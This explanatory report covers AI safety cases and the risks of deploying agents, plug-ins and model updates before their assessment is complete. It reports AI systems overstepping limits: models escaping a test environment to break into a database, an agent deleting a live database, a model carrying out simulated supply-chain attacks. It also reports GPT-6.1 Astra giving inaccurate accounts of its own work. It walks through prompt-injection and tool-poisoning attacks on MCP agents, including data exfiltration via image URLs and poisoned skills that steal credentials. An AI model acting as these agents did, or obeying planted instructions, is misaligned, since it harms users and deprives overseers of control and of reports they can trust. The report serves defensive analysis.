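# Deploying AI tools, plug-ins and urgent model changes before their safety assessment is complete

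## What is a safety case, and what does it mean to deploy before it is complete?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft. Since about 2024, researchers and developers have been trying to adapt the idea to AI systems, which change far more often than reactors do. Companies add tools to AI products every week, and sometimes alter a model already in use within days to fix a fault. When they release these changes, the safety case may be unfinished or may describe an earlier version of the system.

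Safety cases took shape in Britain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal start to the nuclear industry in 1965. Offshore oil adopted them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Under the older approach, operators followed detailed rules written by regulators, whereas a safety case requires the operator to show that the risks are under control. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, the British guide for military aircraft, compares this to a trial with the presumption of innocence reversed, so the system counts as unsafe until somebody proves it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies that presumption to the most capable AI models. It also says that a safety case must reach a conclusion about outcomes, because running the best available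 tests or following a standard exactly does not by itself show that a system is safe enough.

A safety case has three parts. The claim is what the developer asserts, the evidence is the test results or records it relies on, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. People most often neglect the argument. The safety engineer Tim Kelly, whose work the aviation manual draws heavily on, observed that an argument needs evidence to support it, and that even a large amount of evidence is unexplained without an argument. Feakins and colleagues find such unexplained evidence in recent work on AI. One published framework attaches test evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no reasoning in between.

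### An office agent and its safety case

An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as email, files or payments. Many tools now connect to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a program that offers tools this way is an MCP server. A plug-in is an installable package that gives an agent tools, instructions or both. According to Anthropic's *Plugins reference* for its programming agent Claude Code, one plug-in can include skills (folders of instructions for particular jobs), further agents and MCP servers, so a single installation may change a lot at once.

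A configuration is the exact combination of model version, instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards in use. Two customers of the same product can easily have different configurations. For example, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "dots", always-on agents that work across whichever apps the user connects, under rules the user can set, with a separate check before the agent acts.

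Suppose a firm wants an agent that reads its employees' email and drafts replies. The configuration consists of one fixed model version, a page of instructions, a tool that reads the mailbox, a tool that saves drafts, and a safety classifier, meaning a separate, smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. An employee reads every draft and decides whether to send it. The firm will tolerate at most one draft in 10,000 that discloses confidential material to the wrong person. Its safety case, much reduced, might look like this:

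| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: in this configuration, the agent is acceptably safe for drafting replies to staff email | The agent could do harm by acting on the mailbox itself or by writing a harmful draft. The sub-claims cover both routes. | A list of hazards that staff and engineers drew up together |
| Sub-claim 1: the agent cannot send, forward or delete email | Neither tool can do these things, and the mail server refuses such requests from the agent's account. | Permission settings; a log of attempts to make the agent send or delete |
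| Sub-claim 2: at most one draft in 10,000 discloses confidential material to the wrong person | The model rarely writes such drafts, even when an incoming email contains planted instructions, and the classifier stops some of the rest. | Test results for this model version, with these instructions and this classifier |

The employee who reads each draft is an extra layer of protection, which the firm prudently left out of the figure in sub-claim 2. If the firm had counted that layer, it would have needed evidence that people read the drafts and kept reading them after the first week. The aviation manual makes the same point about pilots' logbooks, which prove little about current practice unless supervisors keep checking them.

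Sub-claim 1 hardly depends on the model and would hold even if the model behaved badly. Sub-claim 2 depends on how this particular model behaves. The top claim also depends on the easily missed assumption that the list of hazards is complete. If drafts can do harm in a way nobody listed, the top claim can be false even when both sub-claims are true.

### Changing a system already in use

The firm now wants to change something. How much of the table survives depends on what it changes.

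Adding a tool that sends email immediately makes sub-claim 1 false. The tests behind sub-claim 2 still describe how the model wrote drafts without the new tool, but the employee may no longer be able to stop a bad draft before it is sent. Rewriting the page of instructions is a smaller change because the permissions stay the same. But Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, stress that these models behave differently depending on their prompts, so the drafting tests are only indirect evidence of how the model will behave under the new instructions until someone repeats them.

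A new safety classifier does not change the model, so results for the model on its own still hold, but results for the model and classifier together no longer apply. After a fine-tune, which is further training that changes the model's weights, every behavioural test in the table describes a predecessor of the model in use. Only the evidence about things outside the model, such as the mail server's refusals, carries over. Rollback, the return to an earlier configuration, can make the old evidence valid again, but only if everything else is restored too, because nobody has tested the old model with, for example, a new sending tool.

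The firm may not even know that a change has happened. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on models that another company maintains and may update without notice.

An organisation can also put an unchanged system to a new use. *Urgent Operational Requirements* (Cant and Mahony, 2011), a study of rushed military purchases, treats this as a separate category from building a new system or modifying one in service. Its main example, the Nimrod aircraft, involved both a new use and a modification. During the Falklands War of 1982, the Royal Air Force urgently needed the Nimrod to fly longer missions, so engineers fitted it for refuelling in the air. Pipes close to a very hot duct then carried fuel in flight for the first time. In 2006 a Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan, and the official review concluded that fuel from the refuelling system had most likely ignited on that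 duct. The Nimrod had a safety case by then, but its writers had not properly assessed the fire hazard. A similar change for the office agent would be moving it from the sales team's email to the legal department's. Revising a safety case starts with tracing which claims and evidence such a change affects.

### Four situations that look alike

Someone who complains that a company released an AI tool "without a safety assessment" could mean four quite different things.

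In the simplest case, nobody made a safety assessment. An employee saw a demonstration of an AI agent, liked it and connected it to the company mailbox. Because nobody has written down a safety claim, nobody can say what evidence is missing.

A team that has started its assessment but not finished it is in a better position, because it can identify what is missing. It may know, for example, that the permission tests are complete and the tests with planted instructions are half done. Aviation developers build a safety case in stages. The manual follows Kelly in describing a preliminary case, which sets out how the developer will meet the safety requirements, an interim case after the first design, and an operational case just before the system enters its intended service. An early case can be adequate for some decisions, such as whether a planned trial is safe to run, and still fall well short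 of what full service needs.

A developer may also finish a safety assessment but not publish it. AI companies often release a system card, a report on a model's or product's tests and safeguards, but a missing card does not prove that no tests were done. Buhl and colleagues expect that safety cases may not be fully public, and may be too long and technical for outsiders to scrutinise easily. Users may be as safe with an unpublished assessment as with a published one, but they have no way to tell.

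Finally, the developer may have finished the assessment for a different configuration. This is probably the easiest situation to overlook, because an approved assessment exists. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues list testing a different version by mistake as one way that software tests can fail to support a claim. With AI products, the same mismatch can arise without a mistake, because the product can change after testing. A developer can allow for some changes in advance. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a margin for a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, plus a certain amount of further training. Once the system has used up that margin, the developer must prepare a new case.

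It is doubtful that a developer could produce a complete safety case for the most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. When Anthropic published three sketches of possible arguments in 2024, it estimated that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages, and judged that none of the three fully dealt with the risk of a model sabotaging its developer's work. Feakins and colleagues apply a stricter standard, under which a safety case begins with development and continues until the system is retired, so one that a developer writes only at release is already late.

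By that standard, probably every frontier AI system in use was deployed before its safety case was complete, so the phrase doesn't distinguish one deployment from another. A more workable test is whether the developer has finished the assessment that its own policy, its regulator or its customer requires for the configuration about to go into use. The office agent passes if the firm has the evidence listed in its table and nothing in the configuration has changed since.

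### Too little evidence or too much risk

A system may be safe even if its assessment is unfinished. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "assurance deficit" for any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence in a safety argument. Evidence that fills the gap may support the safety claim or count against it. Their example is a program that nobody has checked for infinite loops. Checking it might reveal a loop or show that there are none.

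Suppose testers have examined 300 of the office agent's drafts and found no leak. If the true leak rate is *p*, and the drafts are independent and resemble real work, the chance of finding no leak is (1 − *p*)^300. For a leak rate of one in 100, that is about 5%, so 300 clean drafts are just about enough to rule out that rate with 95% confidence. The firm's limit is one in 10,000, and the testers would need roughly 30,000 clean drafts to rule out anything above it with the same confidence. The agent may well meet the limit already, but 300 drafts are too few to show it.

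Suppose a different agent has leaked 100 times in 100,000 test drafts. This is excellent evidence that its leak rate is about one in 1,000, ten times the limit, so more testing will not help. The firm can repair the agent, confine it to work where leaks matter less, or have an authorized person accept a higher risk than usual for a stated reason.

The firm has more options with the first agent. The University of York's *Managing assurance deficits* lists four responses to a gap in knowledge: change the design, restrict how people use the system, gather the missing information, or accept the risk the gap creates. Restrictions can be loosened as experience accumulates, so the firm might let the agent answer only internal email until it has collected the 30,000 drafts. Military aviation has a separate kind of clearance for each of the two problems.

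When a safety case's top claim can only be true or false, it is hard to see the difference between a system that is probably within the limit, on thin evidence, and one that is certainly over it. A developer could not give an unqualified yes for either system, but the two call for different decisions. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that developers often cannot honestly assert a top claim without qualification, and asks what level of confidence should go with it.

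The two problems overlap in one respect. A manager who approves the first agent because "there is no sign of a problem" may be accepting a leak rate close to a hundred times the limit, since the tests have not excluded it. Cant and Mahony see the same difficulty in urgent military purchases. They argue that a short project can overspend only by a limited amount, but its safety risk can still be large. To weigh that risk sensibly against the need, commanders have to know roughly how large it is, which takes a reasonably rigorous safety case that urgent projects tend to lack.

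### Use inside the developer and outside it

"Deployment" also includes use inside the company that developed the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes three stages: research, where the company trains and tests models in isolated environments; internal deployment, where its employees use them for practical work; and external deployment, where outside people and organisations get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

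A model can harm people outside the company before its release, so internal deployment may put more than the company at risk. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports two incidents from July 2026. In one, OpenAI models that were not available to the public escaped from a test environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In the other, an unreleased model got onto the internet against instructions and posted its benchmark results there. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, which OpenAI's own scheme would class as research, so it is not quite a case of staff use going wrong.

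Internal and public deployment also need different evidence. A developer has relatively few employees and can watch them closely, and OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. But some employees use versions without the public product's safeguards, and a model used inside an AI company may be writing the code for its successor. A safety case for one setting therefore does not automatically apply to the other, even when the model and its tools are the same.

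## How often do AI tools reach users before their assessment is finished, and why?

Nobody has counted how often AI tools go into use before their assessment is finished. A count would require the date each developer finished its assessment, which developers rarely publish. Researchers have instead counted how many developers publish any safety tests of their agents, and journalists have described several products that came out before their safety reports. This evidence suggests that early release is common but doesn't show how common.

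### What the AI Agent Index counts

The fullest survey is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), which describes 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. Twelve are chat assistants with tools, five work through a web browser, and thirteen are platforms on which businesses build agents. All are publicly available, general-purpose products that require no programming skill. The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from websites, manuals and published papers, then gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries. About a quarter replied, and only four of the thirty sent substantive comments. The researchers did not test any of the agents.

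The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. Just four agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* adds that 13 agents work at "frontier levels" of autonomy, and that nine of those disclose no safety evaluation of the agent itself. Information was scarcest for the business platforms, where a firm would probably look for an email agent. These lacked 66% of the safety information the researchers looked for.

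Some of the 25 agents may have been tested. The researchers wrote "None found" where they found nothing public, and "None" only where they had confirmed that nothing existed. For example, a security company tried to break into HubSpot's Breeze agents, but HubSpot published neither the methods nor the results.

The Index also did not count tests of the underlying model. Most of the agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, whose makers publish safety tests. Leon Staufer, who led the survey, told the university that many developers concentrate on the model and disclose little about the agent they have built on it. In those cases, the existing assessment covers the model without the agent's tools, memory and instructions.

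The Index could also miss early releases. If a developer published a system card three weeks after launch, the agent would look fully documented by the end of the year.

### Products that came before their reports

OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web in many steps and writes a report, before publishing its system card. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced the product on 2 February 2025, and subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan got it first. The system card appeared 23 days later, on the same day that OpenAI began extending the agent to its $20-a-month subscribers, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted.

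OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) states that the company did rigorous safety testing before the launch to Pro users. If so, OpenAI had finished its assessment by then but had not published it. Users could not have relied on an older card in the meantime, because Deep Research ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI did not release as a standalone model until April. In *We're in Deep Research*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the launch went strongly against the spirit of promises AI companies had made at the White House and at a summit in Seoul.

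Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to classify. *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) introduced it on 25 March 2025 as Google's most intelligent model, labelled "experimental", with no safety report. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quoted a spokesperson on 2 April as saying that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". A six-page model card followed on 16 April, 22 days after launch. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) left the results on dangerous capabilities to a separate report "coming soon" and postponed the full technical report until after the model's general release.

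*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) gives two possible explanations from Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank. Google might have released the model before finishing its safety tests, or it might have finished them and decided to withhold the results until the model left preview. The spokesperson's statement favours the second explanation but leaves open whether every test was complete. Google denied breaking any commitment, but in an August 2025 letter a group of British lawmakers accused it of doing so (Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025).

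OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a technical safety report for it. According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI's reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since the company's newer reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. But OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than its predecessor, GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risks below the company's limit. Outsiders had only the assessment of GPT-4o, so they did not know whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that limit.

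It is hard to say how much practice had changed by late 2026, but there are some encouraging signs. Later in 2025 Google delayed the wider release of Deep Think, a slower and more powerful reasoning mode, explaining in its *Gemini 2.5* update that it was taking extra time for safety evaluations. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. But outside testing of this kind is not new, since the institute had also received earlier Gemini models for evaluation.

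These examples all come from two of the largest developers, but the Index found the widest gaps among companies that build products on other companies' models. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had already found little safety information, but it used broader selection criteria, so the two editions do not show a trend. The survey's *Further Details* page still describes a snapshot from the end of 2025. Some laws now require developers to publish more, and a later section covers them.

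### Six months of work on one model

The reports on deep research and Gemini were about three weeks late. A safety case can take much longer. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and needed about six months to publish its argument that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at the company, considers this the first safety case from a leading developer to deal with misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. (Anthropic itself uses the more modest name "risk report", because the methods are less rigorous than those of older industries.)

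In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) explained what took up the team's time. The team had expected to argue separately that the model was not capable enough to do catastrophic damage, that it had no inclination to, and that people would catch it if it tried, but none of these arguments was strong enough alone. Current models can already do a fair amount of harm if no one monitors them. The team couldn't rule out rare lapses in which the model departs from its usual character, and no leading developer had all the monitoring it would need to be sure of catching them.

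The team listed nine representative routes to catastrophe, such as the model stealing its own weights or tampering with the results of safety experiments. It then assembled a few dozen smaller claims and wrote a couple of pages on each route. The report came to about 60 pages.

Gathering information took most of the last several months. The team asked hundreds of colleagues what would happen if the model did a particular strange thing: who would see it, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond. They found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered for two or three of the nine routes. METR, an independent evaluator, and a separate team inside Anthropic then reviewed the report. Both disagreed with some of the details but accepted the conclusion.

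People were using Claude Opus 4 while Anthropic was still assessing it. Anthropic broke none of its own rules by releasing the model first. The report was a pilot, and the company did not commit until late 2025 to writing one for every future model that advances the frontier.

Developers can plan and release new models faster than a team can complete a six-month safety case. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, with GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. A six-month safety case started on the day GPT-6 Astra came out would finish in March 2027, about five months after the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

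Tools can change without a new model. Deep research gained a visual browser in July 2025, and since February 2026 users have been able to connect it to any app or MCP server. Its system card, from February 2025, describes an agent that browses the web, reads files its user provides and runs code, so a firm cannot use it to judge whether the agent is safe to connect to the company mailbox.

Developers should not need six months for every safety case. Information such as who gets the alert when a model misbehaves depends mostly on the company, so much of it should carry over to the next case, and Bowman expects later reports to take less time. But even a team that needed only one month would fall behind a product whose tools change every week, unless it could revise only the affected parts of the case.

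### Competition between developers

Critics most often blame competition. Bankston called Gemini's late and thin model card part of "a race to the bottom", and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown. Both readings are plausible, but neither critic had inside knowledge of how long Google's tests took.

Better evidence comes from OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it tests for dangerous capabilities and decides what to release. According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI said in the new version that it would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. A rival's release could therefore affect OpenAI's decision without changing the model's test results. Some governance experts praised OpenAI for being open about this,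 and others were alarmed.

Company heads also seem to feel competitive pressure. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). They would have less reason to ask for a general slowdown if each company could easily slow down alone. Still, none of this evidence shows that a company cut a particular test short to beat a rival. Proof would probably have to come from someone who worked on the tests.

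### The Pentagon's 30-day target

On 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange for the latest models to be in use "within 30 days of public release". Meeting this target will be a primary criterion for buying models. The department's strategy memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

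It also lists testing, certification and authorisations to operate (formal permissions to run software on military networks) among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in statute. In a speech, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called barriers in testing and evaluation "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

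A supplier that needed six months for a safety case could meet the 30-day target only by starting well before public release or by delivering the model with the case unfinished. The memo makes clear that the department would rather risk an unfinished safety case than a delay.

In practice the department has been slower. In December 2025 officials said that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's portal for AI tools. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they arrived on 31 August 2026, almost nine months later. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing. Both suppliers were new to the portal, and updates to a model already there may well be faster.

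It is also unclear how much that testing covered the models' behaviour. Both products cleared Impact Level 5, a standard for systems that store and process sensitive unclassified data, but a chatbot could keep its data secure and still give a logistics officer bad advice.

The department is trying out AI agents that do some of the paperwork for authorisations (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). The Army started a faster accreditation scheme for outside software in October and plans to add frontier AI models to its security testing (Mitchell, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, 2026). If these tools work, the department could do the same checks in less time.

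The White House has since extended the policy in a presidential memo of 5 June 2026, which gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their purchasing rules for "rapid onboarding" of advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*. Engadget's *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'* reports that the memo also forbids anyone to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the military depends on without prior approval. This would stop a supplier from quietly changing a model that the military had already assessed, but it might also delay an urgent safety fix.

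A bipartisan Senate bill would push for more oversight of commercial models that the military already uses, through new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, October 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

### Defenders under attack and employees in a hurry

People who defend computer networks have a different reason to hurry. If an AI model can find the flaw an intruder is using, a week spent testing the model leaves that flaw open for another week. There is little evidence that this has led anyone to use an unassessed tool. OpIndia's *Pentagon signs deals with 8 major tech companies to deploy AI* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Anthropic's Mythos model a "separate national security moment" that required the whole government to harden its networks. The National Security Agency was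 reportedly exploring its use, although the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic as a supplier. This was preparation for future attacks rather than an emergency deployment during one.

There are no good figures on how often employees connect an agent to company systems without asking, and so without any safety assessment, but it is easy to do. Every product in the AI Agent Index works with minimal setup, and 20 of the 30 support MCP, so an employee can often add a new tool without help from the IT department.

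Demand is also high where employers allow such agents. Edwards reports that GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents by July 2026. This use was approved, so the figures don't directly measure rule-breaking. But no one will write a 60-page safety case for each of 100,000 agents, and an employee who had to wait for one might well be tempted to proceed without it.

Sometimes no one is clearly responsible for the assessment. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a business platform as a joint product. The company that runs the platform can't foresee every way its customers will use it, and the customer can't inspect the model. Each may reasonably assume the other has checked the combination.

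### The model OpenAI held back

Companies sometimes stop a release because of their own tests. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October. Most public information about the decision comes from an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the Wall Street Journal.

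Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes went beyond the limits of its task by carrying on without the user's permission and using external tools when that was unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of its work, including what it had and had not done. OpenAI found it more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Jain said it had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the article does not name.

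GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved by becoming less "lazy", meaning less likely to take shortcuts on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and safety, in which a model that persists through difficult work may also continue when it should stop and ask.

Going beyond instructions and misreporting actions are especially serious failures in an agent, because a user who hands over a long task usually relies on the agent's own report to know what it did. If the agent does both, the user may never find out.

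This is good evidence that internal testing can stop a scheduled release, even at a company under heavy competitive pressure. It is only one case, though, and the Free Press Journal calls it rare. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny at the time. Its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and on 20 September another research model got around its restrictions and reached the internet during training. It is hard to know whether the same test results would have stopped the release if OpenAI had been under less scrutiny.

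The bar that Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet" is not public either. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier, had its own problems staying within limits. Eastern Eye reports that it carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs in the British institute's simulations, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and warned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation, so the results do not show how often the released product would do this.

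Going by its name, GPT-6.1 Astra was a minor update to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just assessed and released. If OpenAI had relied on that earlier assessment, it would have missed both problems.

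## Why can a new tool or plug-in invalidate an earlier assessment?

A new tool can make an earlier assessment wrong even if the model stays the same. It gives the agent untested abilities and permissions, brings in text from outside, and may interact badly with the tools already there. The tool can also change after it is approved.

Suppose the firm with the office email agent adds a tool that opens web pages. Customers often put links in their emails, and the agent could write better replies if it read the linked pages. The tool looks harmless because it only reads pages. The agent still cannot send, forward or delete email, so sub-claim 1 in the firm's safety case remains true.

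However, the agent opens a page by sending a request to whoever runs the website, and the address in that request can contain information. An agent that has just read a confidential email could put part of it into the address. The employee who checks the drafts would not notice, because the leak would not be in a draft. The firm's list of hazards had two routes to harm, acting on the mailbox and writing a harmful draft. The new tool has opened a third, so both sub-claims can now be true while the top claim is false.

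Salesforce's sales agent had a similar weakness. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) describes ForcedLeak, a case in which a sales enquiry contained hidden instructions. When an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent looked up sensitive records and sent them out in the web address of an image.

### New abilities and borrowed permissions

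Tests of the agent without the web tool cannot show how often it would misuse the tool or how much harm its ordinary mistakes could do with it. An agent that occasionally misunderstands an instruction will write a few bad drafts if it can only write drafts, but it can do lasting damage if it can delete things. Replit's programming agent, with no attacker involved, deleted a live database containing more than 1,200 executives' records during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software.

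Help Net Security took these cases from a white paper by Noma Security, which examined hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills. The most common risk in both was the ability to change data or settings. Most plug-in research comes from security companies like Noma, which gain customers when people worry about plug-ins, so it is worth checking what each study counted.

A tool also often runs with the permissions of the person who installed it. In a single week, the MCP servers on one administrator's workstation made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall, according to Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*. Any faulty or malicious code in those servers would have had the same access.

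Users can easily grant more access than they realise. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (2026) reports a test in which the company Ox Security connected Claude Code to a malicious MCP server. The server first requested a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". It then requested a sensitive file and received it without another permission prompt. Anthropic replied that the option worked as documented and that the model's ability to spot malicious content was not a security boundary. The test used an old model, Haiku 3.5, and a newer one might have refused the second request, but by Anthropic's own account a safety case should not depend on that.

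### Text that the agent may obey

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions into text that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, in the hope that the agent will follow them. A language model processes the outside text along with its user's request and cannot reliably tell which of the two to follow.

The firm tested its agent with planted instructions in emails. It has no such results for web pages, which can be much longer than an email and can contain text hidden from human visitors. So the evidence behind sub-claim 2 no longer covers everything the agent reads.

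Tools are another source of outside text. When an agent connects to an MCP server, it receives a description of each tool, which it reads much as it reads the user's request. AI Central's *The Model Context Problem* explains how attackers can hide instructions in these descriptions, an attack known as tool poisoning. A tool that looks like a calculator could have a description containing an instruction to fetch a private file before every calculation. One tool's description can therefore change how the agent uses its other tools.

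The MCPTox benchmark, published in August 2025, measured how often such attacks work by running 1,312 malicious test cases, built around 45 real MCP servers, on 20 agents. According to AI Central, the attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against several models, and 72.8% against OpenAI's o1-mini. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable, apparently because they were better at following instructions. All of these models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. The firm would still have to repeat its tests with the new tool's description loaded before it could say that its own agent resists these attacks.

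Skills are harder to assess because they consist largely of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow. When an agent calls a tool on an MCP server, the firm can log the request and the response. With a skill, Noma points out, the firm can see the agent load the instructions and later delete a file, but it mostly has to guess whether the instructions led to the deletion.

### Twenty tools, 1,140 triples

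Tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together. If one tool reads outside text, another reads confidential data and a third can send information out, an instruction planted in the outside text can make the agent send the data to an attacker. In a case called ContextCrush, a programming agent looked up the documentation for a software library. The documentation contained hidden instructions to copy local files to a place the attacker controlled, and the developer saw only ordinary coding help.

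The office agent already had two of these abilities, since its mailbox contains both strangers' emails and confidential ones. The web tool added the third. A single plug-in can also add all three. Noma found that half of the MCP servers that can communicate with the outside world also take in untrusted text and can access sensitive data.

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. With *n* tools there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples, so 20 tools make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Adding one more tool creates 20 new pairs and 190 new triples. For each combination, 300 clean runs are enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 100, so testing the new pairs and triples to that standard would take 63,000 runs. Noma estimates that a typical large organisation has well over a hundred high-risk tools connected to its agents, and 100 tools make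 161,700 triples.

Most combinations are harmless, so reviewers don't need to test them all. They can label each tool by whether it reads outside text, reads confidential data or sends information out. Suppose that, of 20 tools, five do only the first, four only the second and three only the third. Then 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 triples have all three abilities, and reviewers can find them from the labels without running the agent. This works only if the labels are right. A reviewer who labelled the web tool "read only" would miss every dangerous triple that includes it.

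### Why approval at installation does not last

When a firm approves a plug-in, it approves the copy that someone reviewed and relies on other people's systems to keep delivering that copy. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) divides these systems into hosts (the applications in which agents run), registries (the catalogues where people find MCP servers) and the servers themselves. A change in any of them can alter what the agent does.

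Tools often change or stop working without any attack. Dubey (2026), in *MCP Servers Change Under You*, describes six failures at a web design agency that runs its publishing, customer support and sales records through MCP servers. Sign-ins expired, tools disappeared and servers stopped connecting, while the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. An email agent that lost access to its customer database might keep drafting replies without the facts it needed.

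Someone else can also take over a server's address. Ox Security looked up 5,095 host names of MCP servers and found that over 2% no longer led to a server. Some of those names were for sale, so a stranger could buy one and answer requests meant for the original server.

MCP, the standard that connects agents to tools, can also change. In July 2026 it had its largest revision since its launch. Kale (2026), who builds agent systems of this kind, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moved much of the work of enforcing security from the protocol to the organisations that use it. If that reading is right, a firm whose safety case relied on the protocol for some protection should check who now provides it.

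Some attackers publish harmless plug-ins and make them malicious later. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found attackers copying popular skills on a public registry under similar names. The copies were harmless until many people had installed them, when the attackers added instructions for agents to collect passwords and access keys. A reviewer who examined a copy before that change would have been right to find nothing wrong with it. One family of skills reached 1.7 million installs, although that figure counts repeat installs by the same user.

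Noma considers skills less exposed to this than MCP servers, because a skill is usually a fixed file that someone has to update by hand, while many servers fetch the newest version every time the agent loads them. That probably protected some people who installed an early copy and never updated it, but it did not protect anyone who installed the skill after the change.

### The server that was supposed to stay fixed

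Even when a tool is fixed at one version, the software it depends on can change without anyone noticing. James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, found this in Corelight's lab, where an administrator's workstation ran an MCP server whose configuration named one exact release. Nobody touched the configuration for five weeks, but in that time the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, the other software packages it needs to work. Twenty-three of its 69 packages changed version, including those that handle encryption and login tokens.

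The cause was the launcher, a small program that downloads and starts the server. The developers had published a list of exact versions for all the packages the server depends on, but the launcher did not use it. Whenever the launcher rebuilt the server, it took whichever suitable versions were then available from the public registry. The server's own version number stayed the same, so anyone who compared it with the approved number would have found a match.

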